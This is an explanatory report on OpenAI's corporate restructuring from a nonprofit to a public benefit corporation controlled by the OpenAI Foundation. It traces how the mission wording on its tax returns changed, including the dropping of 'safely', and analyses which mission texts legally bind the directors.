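# OpenAI's for-profit restructuring and the legal force of its mission

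## How did OpenAI go from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation?

OpenAI, the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. Since October 2025 that charity, now named the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a for-profit company, OpenAI Group, which runs the business. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

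Both entities state the same mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it more loosely as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". The term also mattered contractually, because for years Microsoft, a key investor, held rights to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI. The nonprofit has worded its mission in several other ways on its tax returns, and the programmer Simon Willison compared the wordings year by year.

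### The legal terms

OpenAI became a corporation on 8 December 2015, when its founders filed a certificate of incorporation in Delaware. This document gives a corporation's name and purpose.

Stockholders own an ordinary business corporation and can share in its profits, but a nonprofit corporation has no owners. It may earn a great deal of money, but it has to spend that money on its purpose. For a tax-exempt charity, that purpose must be charitable, meaning that it serves the public or some broad part of it. OpenAI's first certificate of incorporation, as quoted by the claim-checking site Lenz, gave the specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The sentence about AGI and all of humanity was added later.

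Directors of any corporation owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty and care. Directors of a business owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders, while directors of a charity owe them to the corporation, its purpose and the people it exists to help. OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) states that the nonprofit's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, to the mission and to its "public beneficiaries".

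Unlike stockholders, the beneficiaries of a charity mostly can't sue directors who betray them. When the beneficiary is the public at large, no one has a stake different from anyone else's, and courts don't want a lawsuit from every member of the public. State law therefore has the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, act on the beneficiaries' behalf. OpenAI answers to Delaware's attorney general because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and to California's because it holds charitable assets there.

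A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with stockholders whose certificate of incorporation also names a public good. Delaware introduced the form in 2013, and Fortune (2025) gives Amalgamated Bank and the online education platform Coursera as examples. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated public good (Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*). This duty is weaker than a duty to put the public good first, and most of the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring is about that difference.

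### A research charity, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company that would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. The co-chairs were Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. OpenAI also hoped that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015) posted a copy of the announcement for the Future of Life Institute the same day, titled *OpenAI Announced*, in which that phrase ends "as is possible safely".

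OpenAI's founders did not want a business answerable to shareholders to be the first to build AGI. They were thinking of Google, which had bought DeepMind, then the leading laboratory in the field. The wish to combine a public purpose with private rewards predated OpenAI. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees, reproduces a 2015 message in which Altman proposed a project whose technology "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit" while its staff got "startup-like compensation if it works".

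The backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI (2024) later counted $137 million in cash received, plus credits and discounts for computing. The shortfall seemed tolerable at first because the founders thought progress depended more on ideas from top researchers than on supercomputers. They changed their minds as larger models trained on more computing power kept getting better. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reported that Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified in 2026 about a six-week period in which the founders considered various other structures for raising money. Musk left the board in February 2018.

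The founders still dispute what they promised each other in these years. Musk testified that by late 2022 he suspected Altman wanted to "steal the charity". OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, according to PBS.

### The capped-profit company, 2019

On 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, saying it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. It wrote that no existing legal form struck the right balance, so it had created a new one, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit fixed in advance, and everything above that limit belonged to the nonprofit.

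OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, for which the cap would apply only after $1 billion in returns. If that stake earned $1.5 billion, the last $500 million would go to the nonprofit. A cap that high could seem meaningless, and TechCrunch reported worries that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI startups. OpenAI answered that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff, in which case even a hundredfold return would leave most of the money for the public. Later investors negotiated their own caps. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was by then in single digits.

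Besides the cap, OpenAI had rules for how decisions were made. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Every investor and employee also signed an agreement that the company's duty to the mission and to the OpenAI Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI printed a warning about this in a large purple box at the front of the paperwork.

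This was an unusually strong commitment for a company that took outside capital, and OpenAI advertised it as such. In May 2023 Altman described the safeguards to the US Congress, including the profit caps, the majority-independent board and the provision reserving AGI technology for the nonprofit to govern. He testified that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary "is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

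### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). In the same statement, the board invoked its duty to advance the mission and pointed out that the independent directors held no equity.

The dismissal lasted four days. Employees protested, and Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to lead a new AI department, Good Morning America reported. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, championed the effort to bring both men back. Her successor, Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence against Altman, according to the newsletter article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. OpenAI announced a new initial board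 made up of Bret Taylor as chair, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors remaining after the dismissal to keep a seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Sam Altman's dismissal. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust. It found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not driven the decision, although people often remember it as a fight over safety. It also found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct did not require removal. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who left, gave a somewhat different account in court in 2026. She testified to growing doubts about whether the board was exercising meaningful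 oversight of the for-profit arm just as the stakes for AI safety were rising, Piedmont Exedra reported.

The two accounts can both be true. Either way, the board had the legal power to remove the chief executive but could not sustain the removal when the staff and the largest commercial partner opposed it. Since then, anyone assessing nonprofit control at OpenAI has had to consider more than the legal documents.

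### The plan to end nonprofit control

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would give up control and receive shares at a fair valuation. It would hire its own staff and pursue charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science.

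OpenAI restructured mainly to raise capital. In 2019 it guessed that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By the end of 2024 major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and investors willing to back OpenAI on that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The existing structure also barred the board from directly considering the interests of the people financing the mission, and made it hard for the nonprofit to do much besides exercise control. With a large block of valuable stock, the nonprofit could become one of the best-resourced charities in history. There is also a serious argument that the mission itself justified the change. The OpenAI Charter says that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient, and that OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turns out. If that is right, a structure that keeps the company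 from raising enough money undermines the mission. Altman later added that the profit caps had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but no longer made sense when there were many.

*Not for Private Gain*, a letter sent to the two attorneys general in April 2025, started from the same mission and reached the opposite conclusion. It argued that the purpose in the certificate is for AGI to benefit humanity, and that building AGI is only one means to that end. Brockman had once said that the goal "isn't to be the ones to build it". If AGI is as powerful and dangerous as OpenAI expects, the letter argued, control over a leading developer is worth more to the charity than any sum of money, so selling it can't serve the purpose. The letter also objected that the public would lose its means of enforcement. At the time, directors owed the public a duty that two elected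 officials could enforce. Under the plan, only stockholders could sue over the balance between profit and benefit, and they have every reason to want it tipped towards profit. The letter warned that removing the caps, as press reports suggested investors wanted, might move an enormous amount of future wealth from the public to those stockholders. It added that OpenAI had not explained why safeguards that Altman recommended to Congress in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024.

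A separate group of nonprofits, led by the San Francisco Foundation, told the authorities that OpenAI "has failed to protect its charitable assets", according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI with Google and Anthropic and argues that the cost of training and running AI pushes all three to resolve such tensions in favour of financial interests, whatever their legal form.

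Both sides could cite the 2019 announcement, in which OpenAI reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes". In the next sentence, it said it was committed to the mission "legally and personally", however the world evolved. The two sides disagree about whether nonprofit control was a means of carrying out the mission or part of the nonprofit's purpose. The board could trade control for something better if it was only a means. The letter's signatories argued that it was part of the purpose, so the board had no authority to give it away.

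### The reversal and the completed deal

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* that the nonprofit would keep control after all, so the attorneys general never had to settle the point in court. OpenAI attributed the decision to talks with both attorneys general's offices and to hearing from civic leaders. It kept the rest of the plan. The subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit as a large shareholder, and ordinary stock would replace the capped-profit structure.

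Investors accepted this arrangement. Altman said SoftBank had reaffirmed a commitment of up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). This weakens the case that raising capital required ending nonprofit control, and suggests that the profit caps had been the larger obstacle.

Many of the critics were unmoved. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had signed the April letter, told Frazier that the announcement had "little impact" on their concerns. Dorff and Whitmer (2025) explain in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that a charity can choose a company's directors without controlling their decisions. Delaware law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation prefer profit to purpose, even if a charity chose them. The old operating agreement had explicitly put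 the mission first. Unless the new company's certificate did the same, that priority would vanish, and the attorneys general might be left supervising a charity that could not carry out what they asked of it. In a letter to California's attorney general on 15 May, OpenAI replied that the new company would "operate subject to the same mission as the nonprofit" and defended the revised plan as one more step in a decade of evolution (OpenAI, 2025).

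The deal closed on 28 October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection after a review of more than a year (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Fortune reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office would not oppose the plan in court, after securing concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. Microsoft agreed to lift restrictions on OpenAI's fundraising and kept access to OpenAI's technology, now including AGI, until 2032. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's continued control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

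### The two entities

The OpenAI Foundation is the original nonprofit under a new name. It appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, and one of its committees oversees safety and security across both organisations. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed, worth about $130 billion, and has a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation also gives money away, and *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and protection against the risks of AI.

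OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation, develops the models, sells the products and raises the capital. It has the same stated mission as the Foundation, and its investors hold ordinary stock with no limit on returns. The two boards have nearly the same members. According to the critics' page OpenAI Report Card, the Foundation had eleven directors in October 2026, and nine of them also sat on OpenAI Group's board.

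## What did the mission statement say, and when did "safely" disappear?

The word "safely" was in the mission statement on OpenAI's tax returns for only two years, 2022 and 2023. OpenAI left it out of the return for 2024, which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, twenty days after the restructuring closed. The press noticed in February 2026.

The return is Form 990, which most US charities file every year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Most of the form concerns money, but a charity must also briefly describe its mission on the first page and again above the account of its programmes. An officer signs the form under penalty of perjury, and anyone can read it. *Openai Inc*, an entry in the nonprofit database run by the investigative newsroom ProPublica, lists one return for each year from 2016 to 2024.

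### Nine returns, six wordings

In 2016 the mission statement was three sentences long. OpenAI's goal was to develop "digital intelligence" for the good of "humanity as a whole", choosing whichever approach was "most likely to" achieve that. It said the work would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology" and to see the benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". It also wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. By 2024 it had replaced the statement with one short sentence.

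| Tax year | Stated aim | Added | Dropped | Safety wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016, 2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole" | First version | – | "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| 2018, 2019 | Same | Nothing | Building AI "as part of a larger community" and sharing plans openly | Same |
| 2020 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity" | "OpenAI believes", for "We think" | "as a whole" | Same |
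| 2021 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity" | Building and deploying the technology itself | "digital intelligence"; "most likely to"; helping the world build | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022, 2023 | Build general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity" | "safely" | Nothing of substance | "safely", and the 2021 phrase |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | "ensure"; "artificial general intelligence"; "all of" | "safely"; responsible deployment of safe AI; "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; wide and even distribution | None |

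The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, and the wording for 2020, 2022 and 2023 comes from the same form for those years. The text for 2016 and 2018 comes from Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a page built from IRS data. For 2017, 2019 and 2021, the table follows the comparison in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026). Intellispect, another site that republishes returns, has the same opening for 2021.

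The removal of "safely" has drawn most of the attention, but the financial phrase had been in use much longer. OpenAI used it in its 2015 founding announcement and on each of its first eight returns, including those for 2019 to 2023, when it already had a for-profit subsidiary with outside investors. Because the phrase was never good evidence that the business was free of financial pressure, its removal isn't good evidence that the pressure suddenly grew. Still, it was the only part of the mission statement that dealt with money, and nothing in the new sentence replaces it.

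The 2021 rewrite was nearly as large as the one in 2024. It changed the stated mission from helping the world build safe AI to having OpenAI build general-purpose AI itself. Willison also notes that the wording became more confident, with "most likely to benefit" humanity changed to "benefits".

In one respect the 2024 wording is more demanding than the version it replaced, because a charity that must "ensure" a good outcome for everyone can't fulfil its mission merely by building AI. Opponents of the restructuring had wanted OpenAI to honour this same sentence before it alarmed people in February 2026. Their letter, *Not for Private Gain*, relied on the sentence as it appears in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

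### The rest of the 2024 return

OpenAI removed "safely" from the mission line, but the word still appears elsewhere in the document. In the account of the year's work, OpenAI explained that it had formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, "recognizing the importance of building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity". That sentence was new that year, and the quoted words are almost exactly the old mission statement. The account ends, as in earlier years, with the hope of "safe, effective, and productive" AI.

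The same passage shows signs of hasty editing. In the 2023 return, OpenAI mentioned a programme called OpenAI Scholars and described the nonprofit as the governing body "for all of OpenAI". A year later the programme had become "OpenAI Foundation Scholars" and the nonprofit governed "all of OpenAI Foundation", which makes little sense. Someone seems to have replaced "OpenAI" with the charity's new name in an existing draft. If so, OpenAI may have written the body of the return with the old mission in mind and changed the mission line separately, although the document doesn't show which came first.

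The nonprofit made $7.6 million in grants in 2024. About $6.3 million of that went to AI safety, going by the purposes listed, so its spending doesn't suggest that it had lost interest in safety. Most of the safety money was for "superalignment", OpenAI's name for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, each received $950,000. But these sums are tiny compared with the budget of the business, and OpenAI paid them before it signed the return with the new wording.

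An earlier deletion may matter more than the removal of "safely". In the 2022 return, OpenAI wrote that its related companies were legally bound to pursue the mission, "such as following uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", and to do so "unencumbered by profit incentives". In the 2023 return, it still wrote that they were legally bound but cut both phrases. Altman signed that return on 13 November 2024, about six weeks before OpenAI published its plan to end nonprofit control. The February 2026 articles by Willison, Ebrahim and Gioino don't mention this cut. Deleting a description of the companies' duties did not itself remove a duty, but the deleted wording linked safety and profit more directly than the mission statement ever had.

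The board cannot easily attribute the new wording to a clerk. According to the 2024 return, an audit committee of only independent directors reviewed and approved the return, and all the directors then received a copy before filing.

### Was the change part of the restructuring?

The return without "safely" covers 2024, when OpenAI still had its capped-profit structure. But it carries the name OpenAI Foundation, which the nonprofit adopted on 28 October 2025, so OpenAI was still editing the return around or after the closing of the deal. The tax year therefore doesn't show that OpenAI dropped the word before the deal, and nobody outside the company knows when it settled on the new mission line.

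The attorneys general of California and Delaware could not have overlooked the change in the signed return, because they finished their reviews in October 2025, before OpenAI signed it. They did have the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which already contained the shorter sentence.

That sentence also predates the restructuring. In its December 2024 post, OpenAI said it had rephrased its mission in 2019, the year it created the capped-profit company. Its 2020 tax return contained both versions. The official mission line was about digital intelligence, while the account of the year's research gave the mission as "the development of Artificial General Intelligence that benefits humanity". So for several years OpenAI used the newer version for most purposes but kept the older one as the official mission on its tax return.

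The most ordinary explanation for the 2024 wording is that OpenAI brought the form into line with its other documents. The restructuring would have been a natural time to do this, since lawyers for two states were examining the certificate. OpenAI also had to list any significant changes to its governing documents on the return, and it listed only the new name. It did not present the shorter mission line as a change in the charity's legal purpose, which depends on other documents.

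This explanation accounts for the new sentence better than for what OpenAI removed. OpenAI could have adopted the certificate's wording and kept a second sentence about deploying AI responsibly, as it had on earlier tax returns. Instead it dropped the remarks about money and safety just as it was giving investors ordinary stock with no limit on returns. That timing is equally consistent with a deliberate change of emphasis and with lawyers preferring the shortest text that matched the certificate. No public document settles which explanation is correct.

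OpenAI reworded the mission five times in nine returns. It dropped the sentence about openness from the return for 2018. Siviq shows that an officer signed that return in November 2019, eight months after OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary. So two of the five rewordings appeared on the first return signed after a change of structure. The other three, including the one that added "safely", did not follow such a change. OpenAI evidently edited this text fairly freely, which makes any single edit weaker evidence of a plan.

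### Ebrahim's argument

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University's Fletcher School who studies nonprofit accountability, brought the change to a wide audience in an article for The Conversation. Fletcher republished it as *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, and Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, also carried it on 17 February 2026. Willison had posted his comparison on 13 February.

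Ebrahim reported that OpenAI had removed both "safely" and the commitment to being unconstrained by financial return as it became a more profit-focused business. He wrote that charities use these public forms to signal their missions, and argued that the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI now ranks profits above the safety of its products. He thought the context supported this reading. Investors had put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company. Several lawsuits also accused OpenAI of causing harm through its products, including wrongful death and psychological manipulation.

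He called the restructuring "a test case" for how society supervises organisations that could do both enormous good and catastrophic harm. In his view, the test is whether the new arrangements can keep such a company working for the public once its investors expect a normal return. He acknowledged that the deal included safeguards, such as a committee that can halt a release and a rule that OpenAI Group's directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues. But he argued that it will be hard to hold the directors to safety if the mission doesn't mention it, and he pointed out that almost the same people sit on both boards. He concluded that OpenAI's board had apparently abandoned its mission of safety and that the two attorneys general had let it happen.

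Ebrahim's argument about oversight is stronger than his inference from the deleted word. A rule requiring directors to consider only the mission is more useful for oversight if the mission mentions safety, whatever OpenAI's motives were. The evidence for an "explicit" signal about priorities is weaker, because the new sentence doesn't mention priorities and OpenAI had been using it elsewhere for years. Ebrahim also doesn't mention that "safely" had been on the form for only two years, so a reader could easily take it for a founding promise. He treats the Foundation's 26 percent stake as the loss of nearly three-quarters of its control, although the Foundation still appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors.

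### Errors in the coverage, and OpenAI's side

In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, published in Fortune on 23 February, Gioino (2026) wrote that "safely" was in every IRS filing before the 2024 return. The word was in only two of those eight filings, but all eight contained the phrase "safe AI technology", so the 2024 return was indeed the first with no reference to safety in its mission line. The wordings reproduced at the end of her article show both points. They also show six versions, which makes five changes, not the six in the headline. She is also wrong that OpenAI removed all references to safety from the form, because "safely" still appears in the account of the year's work.

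Gioino also described the return as the last on which OpenAI claimed tax-exempt status, but nothing in the return supports this. After the restructuring, and under its new name, OpenAI confirmed on the return that it was a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. The Foundation remains a nonprofit and must keep filing, while the business was already for-profit and had no tax-exempt status to give up. The mistake probably comes from treating the two entities as one company that stopped being a charity.

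OpenAI does not appear to have replied to the February coverage. Gioino quoted the company as saying that it had "rephrased" its mission and that the new words served the same goal, but that statement refers to the 2019 rewording, not the later change. It comes from OpenAI's post of 27 December 2024, nearly eleven months before Altman signed the return. To show that OpenAI still talks about safety, Ebrahim cited a sentence from the same post that lists "capability, safety, and positive impact" as things the mission requires.

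The post is nevertheless the closest OpenAI has come to an explanation. In it, the company said it had planned to achieve the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI and share the benefits with the world". On this account, safety is part of the method, so the mission statement loses nothing by omitting it. That position is coherent, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI added "safely" to the mission statement in its tax return for 2022, three years after adopting a mission without the word.

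## Which version of the mission is legally binding?

The purpose clause in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation and the public benefit article in OpenAI Group's certificate both bind directors to the mission. The California agreement, a memorandum of understanding that the nonprofit signed with the state's attorney general on 27 October 2025, reinforces both. The OpenAI Charter has some indirect legal force, while the mission descriptions on Form 990 and the website have almost none. So OpenAI did not change any director's duty when it dropped "safely" from the mission on its tax return. The deletion could still matter as evidence, because the mission sentence in the certificates is short and people can reasonably disagree about whether it covers safety.

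### The Foundation's certificate

Under Article Third of the original certificate, filed in December 2015, the nonprofit's specific purpose was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology would "benefit the public", and the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". It was "not organized for the private gain of any person". The clause contains nothing about AGI or safety. OpenAI attached this text to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it filed with California's registry of charities.

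Not For Private Gain, an open letter, says that OpenAI amended its certificate of incorporation on 23 April 2020. The amendment changed the purpose to "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and kept the wording about private gain. Under the 2015 clause, the nonprofit could fulfil its purpose by funding research, but since 2020 it has had to aim for AGI that benefits everyone, whoever builds it.

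OpenAI's lawyers simplified this history in their May 2025 letter to California, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*. They wrote that the founders "adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity". The founders may well have had that aim, but they did not put it in the certificate. When the lawyers quoted the mission, they cited the OpenAI Charter of 2018.

The certificate ranks highest because it limits what a charity's board can lawfully do. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court held that those who control a limited-purpose charity have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The April 2025 letter cites Delaware case law that an act which clearly threatens those goals is beyond the corporation's powers. Even approval by directors with no conflict of interest can't make such an act binding. No other version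 of OpenAI's mission limits the Foundation's board in this way.

The 2015 certificate also "irrevocably dedicated" the nonprofit's property to the purposes in Article Third, which the board rewrote in 2020. But a charity may use contributions only for the purposes for which it received them, so money donated before 2020 may still be tied to the older clause. How much money this affects is a separate question. In reply to the complaint from the San Francisco Foundation and its allies, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the charitable assets were mainly the nonprofit's equity in the for-profit company, and that nobody had diverted them.

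### OpenAI Group's certificate

Delaware accepted OpenAI Group's certificate, file number 1038155, on 28 October 2025. Article III, headed "Public Benefit", states the company's mission. The California agreement requires this mission to be identical to the Foundation's.

Like Dorff and Whitmer, Not for Private Gain worried in a follow-up letter in May 2025 that the mission would lose its priority unless the new certificate preserved it. The certificate's safety-and-security clause (Article III, second paragraph) preserves that priority on safety and security issues, where directors may consider only the mission. On all other issues, they must still balance the mission against other interests, as Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains.

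OpenAI Group's certificate mentions safety in a rule about how directors make decisions. It is less clear whether the Foundation's certificate does. The sentence that both OpenAI and its critics quote doesn't mention safety. But when Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, finished her review, the Delaware Department of Justice described the nonprofit's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology".

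"Development and distribution" is also a phrase from the 2015 purpose clause. Jennings's office was probably paraphrasing a later part of the current clause, in which case the Foundation's certificate mentions safety too, but in a subordinate place. A press release can't amend a certificate, but even if the office added the words, they matter somewhat because Jennings is one of the two officials who could take the Foundation's directors to court. The same announcement also calls the mission a "public safety mission".

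### Did the deletion change anyone's duty?

Paragraph 3 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) defines the mission as the Foundation's mission "as currently codified in its Certificate of Incorporation". Paragraph 5 relies on that definition when it requires the Foundation's directors to act with loyalty and care "in support and furtherance of the Mission". Paragraph 6 refers to the certificate directly, requiring the board to make the Foundation "carry out its charitable purpose in accordance with its Certificate of Incorporation".

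OpenAI's board can't amend its certificate by describing it differently to the tax authority. A director who argued in 2026 that safety had become less important because the mission on the tax return no longer mentioned it would therefore lose, even if California had never signed an agreement with OpenAI. The agreement also leaves little room for that argument. It contains all the terms between the parties and excludes any other understanding, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. OpenAI signed the return three weeks after the agreement, without amending either the agreement or the purpose clause. The agreement mainly adds OpenAI's written promise to a California official to follow the certificate.

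From OpenAI's *Form 990* (2020) through its return for 2023, the mission line did not match the amended certificate. If the form determined directors' duties, OpenAI's directors would have spent four tax years under a duty that differed from their certificate. They would also have acquired a new duty when OpenAI added "safely" to the 2022 return.

The mismatch goes back even further, to the 2017 registration form. On it, OpenAI told California that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", but the certificate attached to the form did not include this aim. When Public Citizen (2024) asked California to consider dissolving the nonprofit, it quoted the form's description as OpenAI's "express purpose". This mistake is easy to make because the description is more prominent and reads better than the legal clause.

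The mission line on Form 990 informs the IRS and the public, and it must be truthful because an officer swears to the return. A badly wrong description would first raise federal questions about the accuracy of the return and perhaps about the tax exemption. According to OpenAI's lawyers, California refused in April 2025 to let Musk sue in the state's name and said that questions about OpenAI's tax status were for the IRS.

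The website has even less legal force, since OpenAI can edit it at any time and no officer swears to it. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that a public benefit corporation "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission". On its current structure page, it writes that OpenAI Group "is required to advance its stated mission". The second version is a stronger promise, but the directors' duties come from Delaware law and the certificate, not from the website.

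### Does "benefits all of humanity" already include safety?

Since the certificates determine which version is binding, a lot depends on how to read one sentence in them. The case for reading safety into that sentence is fairly intuitive. An AI system that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity, and a board that has to "ensure" that benefit can't ignore what might prevent it.

OpenAI has often read the sentence this way. In his 2023 testimony to Congress, Altman described the mission that directors had a fiduciary duty to further as "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial". In their May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers described the mission once as "developing safe AGI for the benefit of humanity" and elsewhere as to "develop AGI that benefits all of humanity", apparently seeing no difference. Some of the company's fiercest critics also include safety without comment. The April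 2025 letter refers to the "charitable purpose of safely developing AGI for the benefit of humanity".

The safety-and-security clause supports the same reading. It requires directors to consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety, which would be very strange if the mission had no bearing on safety.

On the other reading, "benefits" describes a result, while "safely" describes how it is achieved. A medicine can benefit a population while injuring some of the people who take it. Directors could likewise release a model early and still be pursuing the mission as written, if they decided in good faith that the release would help far more people than it hurt. OpenAI also mentioned safety explicitly when it wanted to. Its Charter refers to "safe and beneficial AGI", and for two years its tax return used the phrase "safely benefits humanity". The word "safely" would add nothing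 to that phrase if benefit already implied safety.

The narrower reading also fits the 2019 announcement, in which OpenAI presented building safe AGI as its primary method, which allows for other methods. Before the restructuring closed, Dorff and Whitmer urged OpenAI to use the new company's certificate to explain in more detail what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone.

The first reading is much stronger for catastrophic risks, since it is hard to imagine a judge accepting that a disaster for humanity was consistent with benefiting all of it. The narrower reading is quite plausible for more ordinary harms, such as a chatbot that damages the mental health of a small share of its users. In those cases, a duty to benefit humanity "safely" would have given an attorney general something more definite to cite. Ebrahim had such harms in mind when he connected the deletion of "safely"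 to the lawsuits over OpenAI's products, and his worry makes more sense for them than for catastrophic ones.

### What the deletion could be evidence of

Courts read a certificate of incorporation much as they read a contract. According to the April 2025 letter, a Delaware court gives the words their plain meaning and considers outside evidence only if they are ambiguous, while California courts consider outside evidence if it supports a meaning the words could reasonably have. Courts in either state could therefore consider the tax return in a dispute about the mission, though more easily in California.

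The deletion probably wouldn't help a board that wanted to play down safety. A court asking what the Foundation's purpose meant when OpenAI adopted it in April 2020 would look for documents from around that time, and the 2018 Charter, the 2019 announcement and the 2020 tax return all mention safe AI. OpenAI made the deletion alone, more than five years later. The deletion is closer in time to OpenAI Group's certificate, which was twenty days old when Altman signed the return that left the word out. But the agreements with the two states are even closer to the certificate, and their safety provisions came out of months of negotiation with OpenAI.

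The deletion might matter more in a dispute about the directors' conduct. If an attorney general accused the Foundation's board of neglecting safety, the absence of "safely" from the mission line could be cited along with other evidence, though it would be weak by itself. OpenAI could reply that it had only copied the certificate, and that the same return still uses "safely" in its account of the year's work.

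Changes to the mission's wording can also affect people who never read certificates of incorporation, including most of OpenAI's staff. Former employees told the court in Musk's lawsuit that the nonprofit structure had been "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent", and OpenAI's lawyers quoted them with approval. People who joined for the mission may notice when its wording changes and draw conclusions about what the company will reward.

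California requires charities above a modest size to file their Form 990 with its registry, so the attorney general's office also receives OpenAI's description of its mission every year. The office could ask OpenAI whether it thinks the shorter sentence means the same as the old one, and a written answer would be better evidence than the deletion.

### Who can change each text

The texts also differ in how hard they are to change.

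| Text | Legal force | Safety wording | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation's certificate of incorporation | Binds the Foundation and its directors | None in the main sentence; probably some in the rest of the clause | The Foundation's directors |
| OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation | Binds OpenAI Group and its directors | Safety-and-security clause | OpenAI Group, with the Foundation's written approval |
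| California agreement | Binds the Foundation towards the attorney general | Requires the safety-and-security clause and a safety committee | The Foundation and the attorney general together |
| OpenAI Charter | Indirect, through the agreements with the two states | "safe and beneficial AGI" | OpenAI, at the risk of a dispute with the states |
| Form 990 mission line | None over directors, but OpenAI must report truthfully | None since the 2024 return | OpenAI, once a year |
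| Website | None over directors | Varies by page | OpenAI, at any time |

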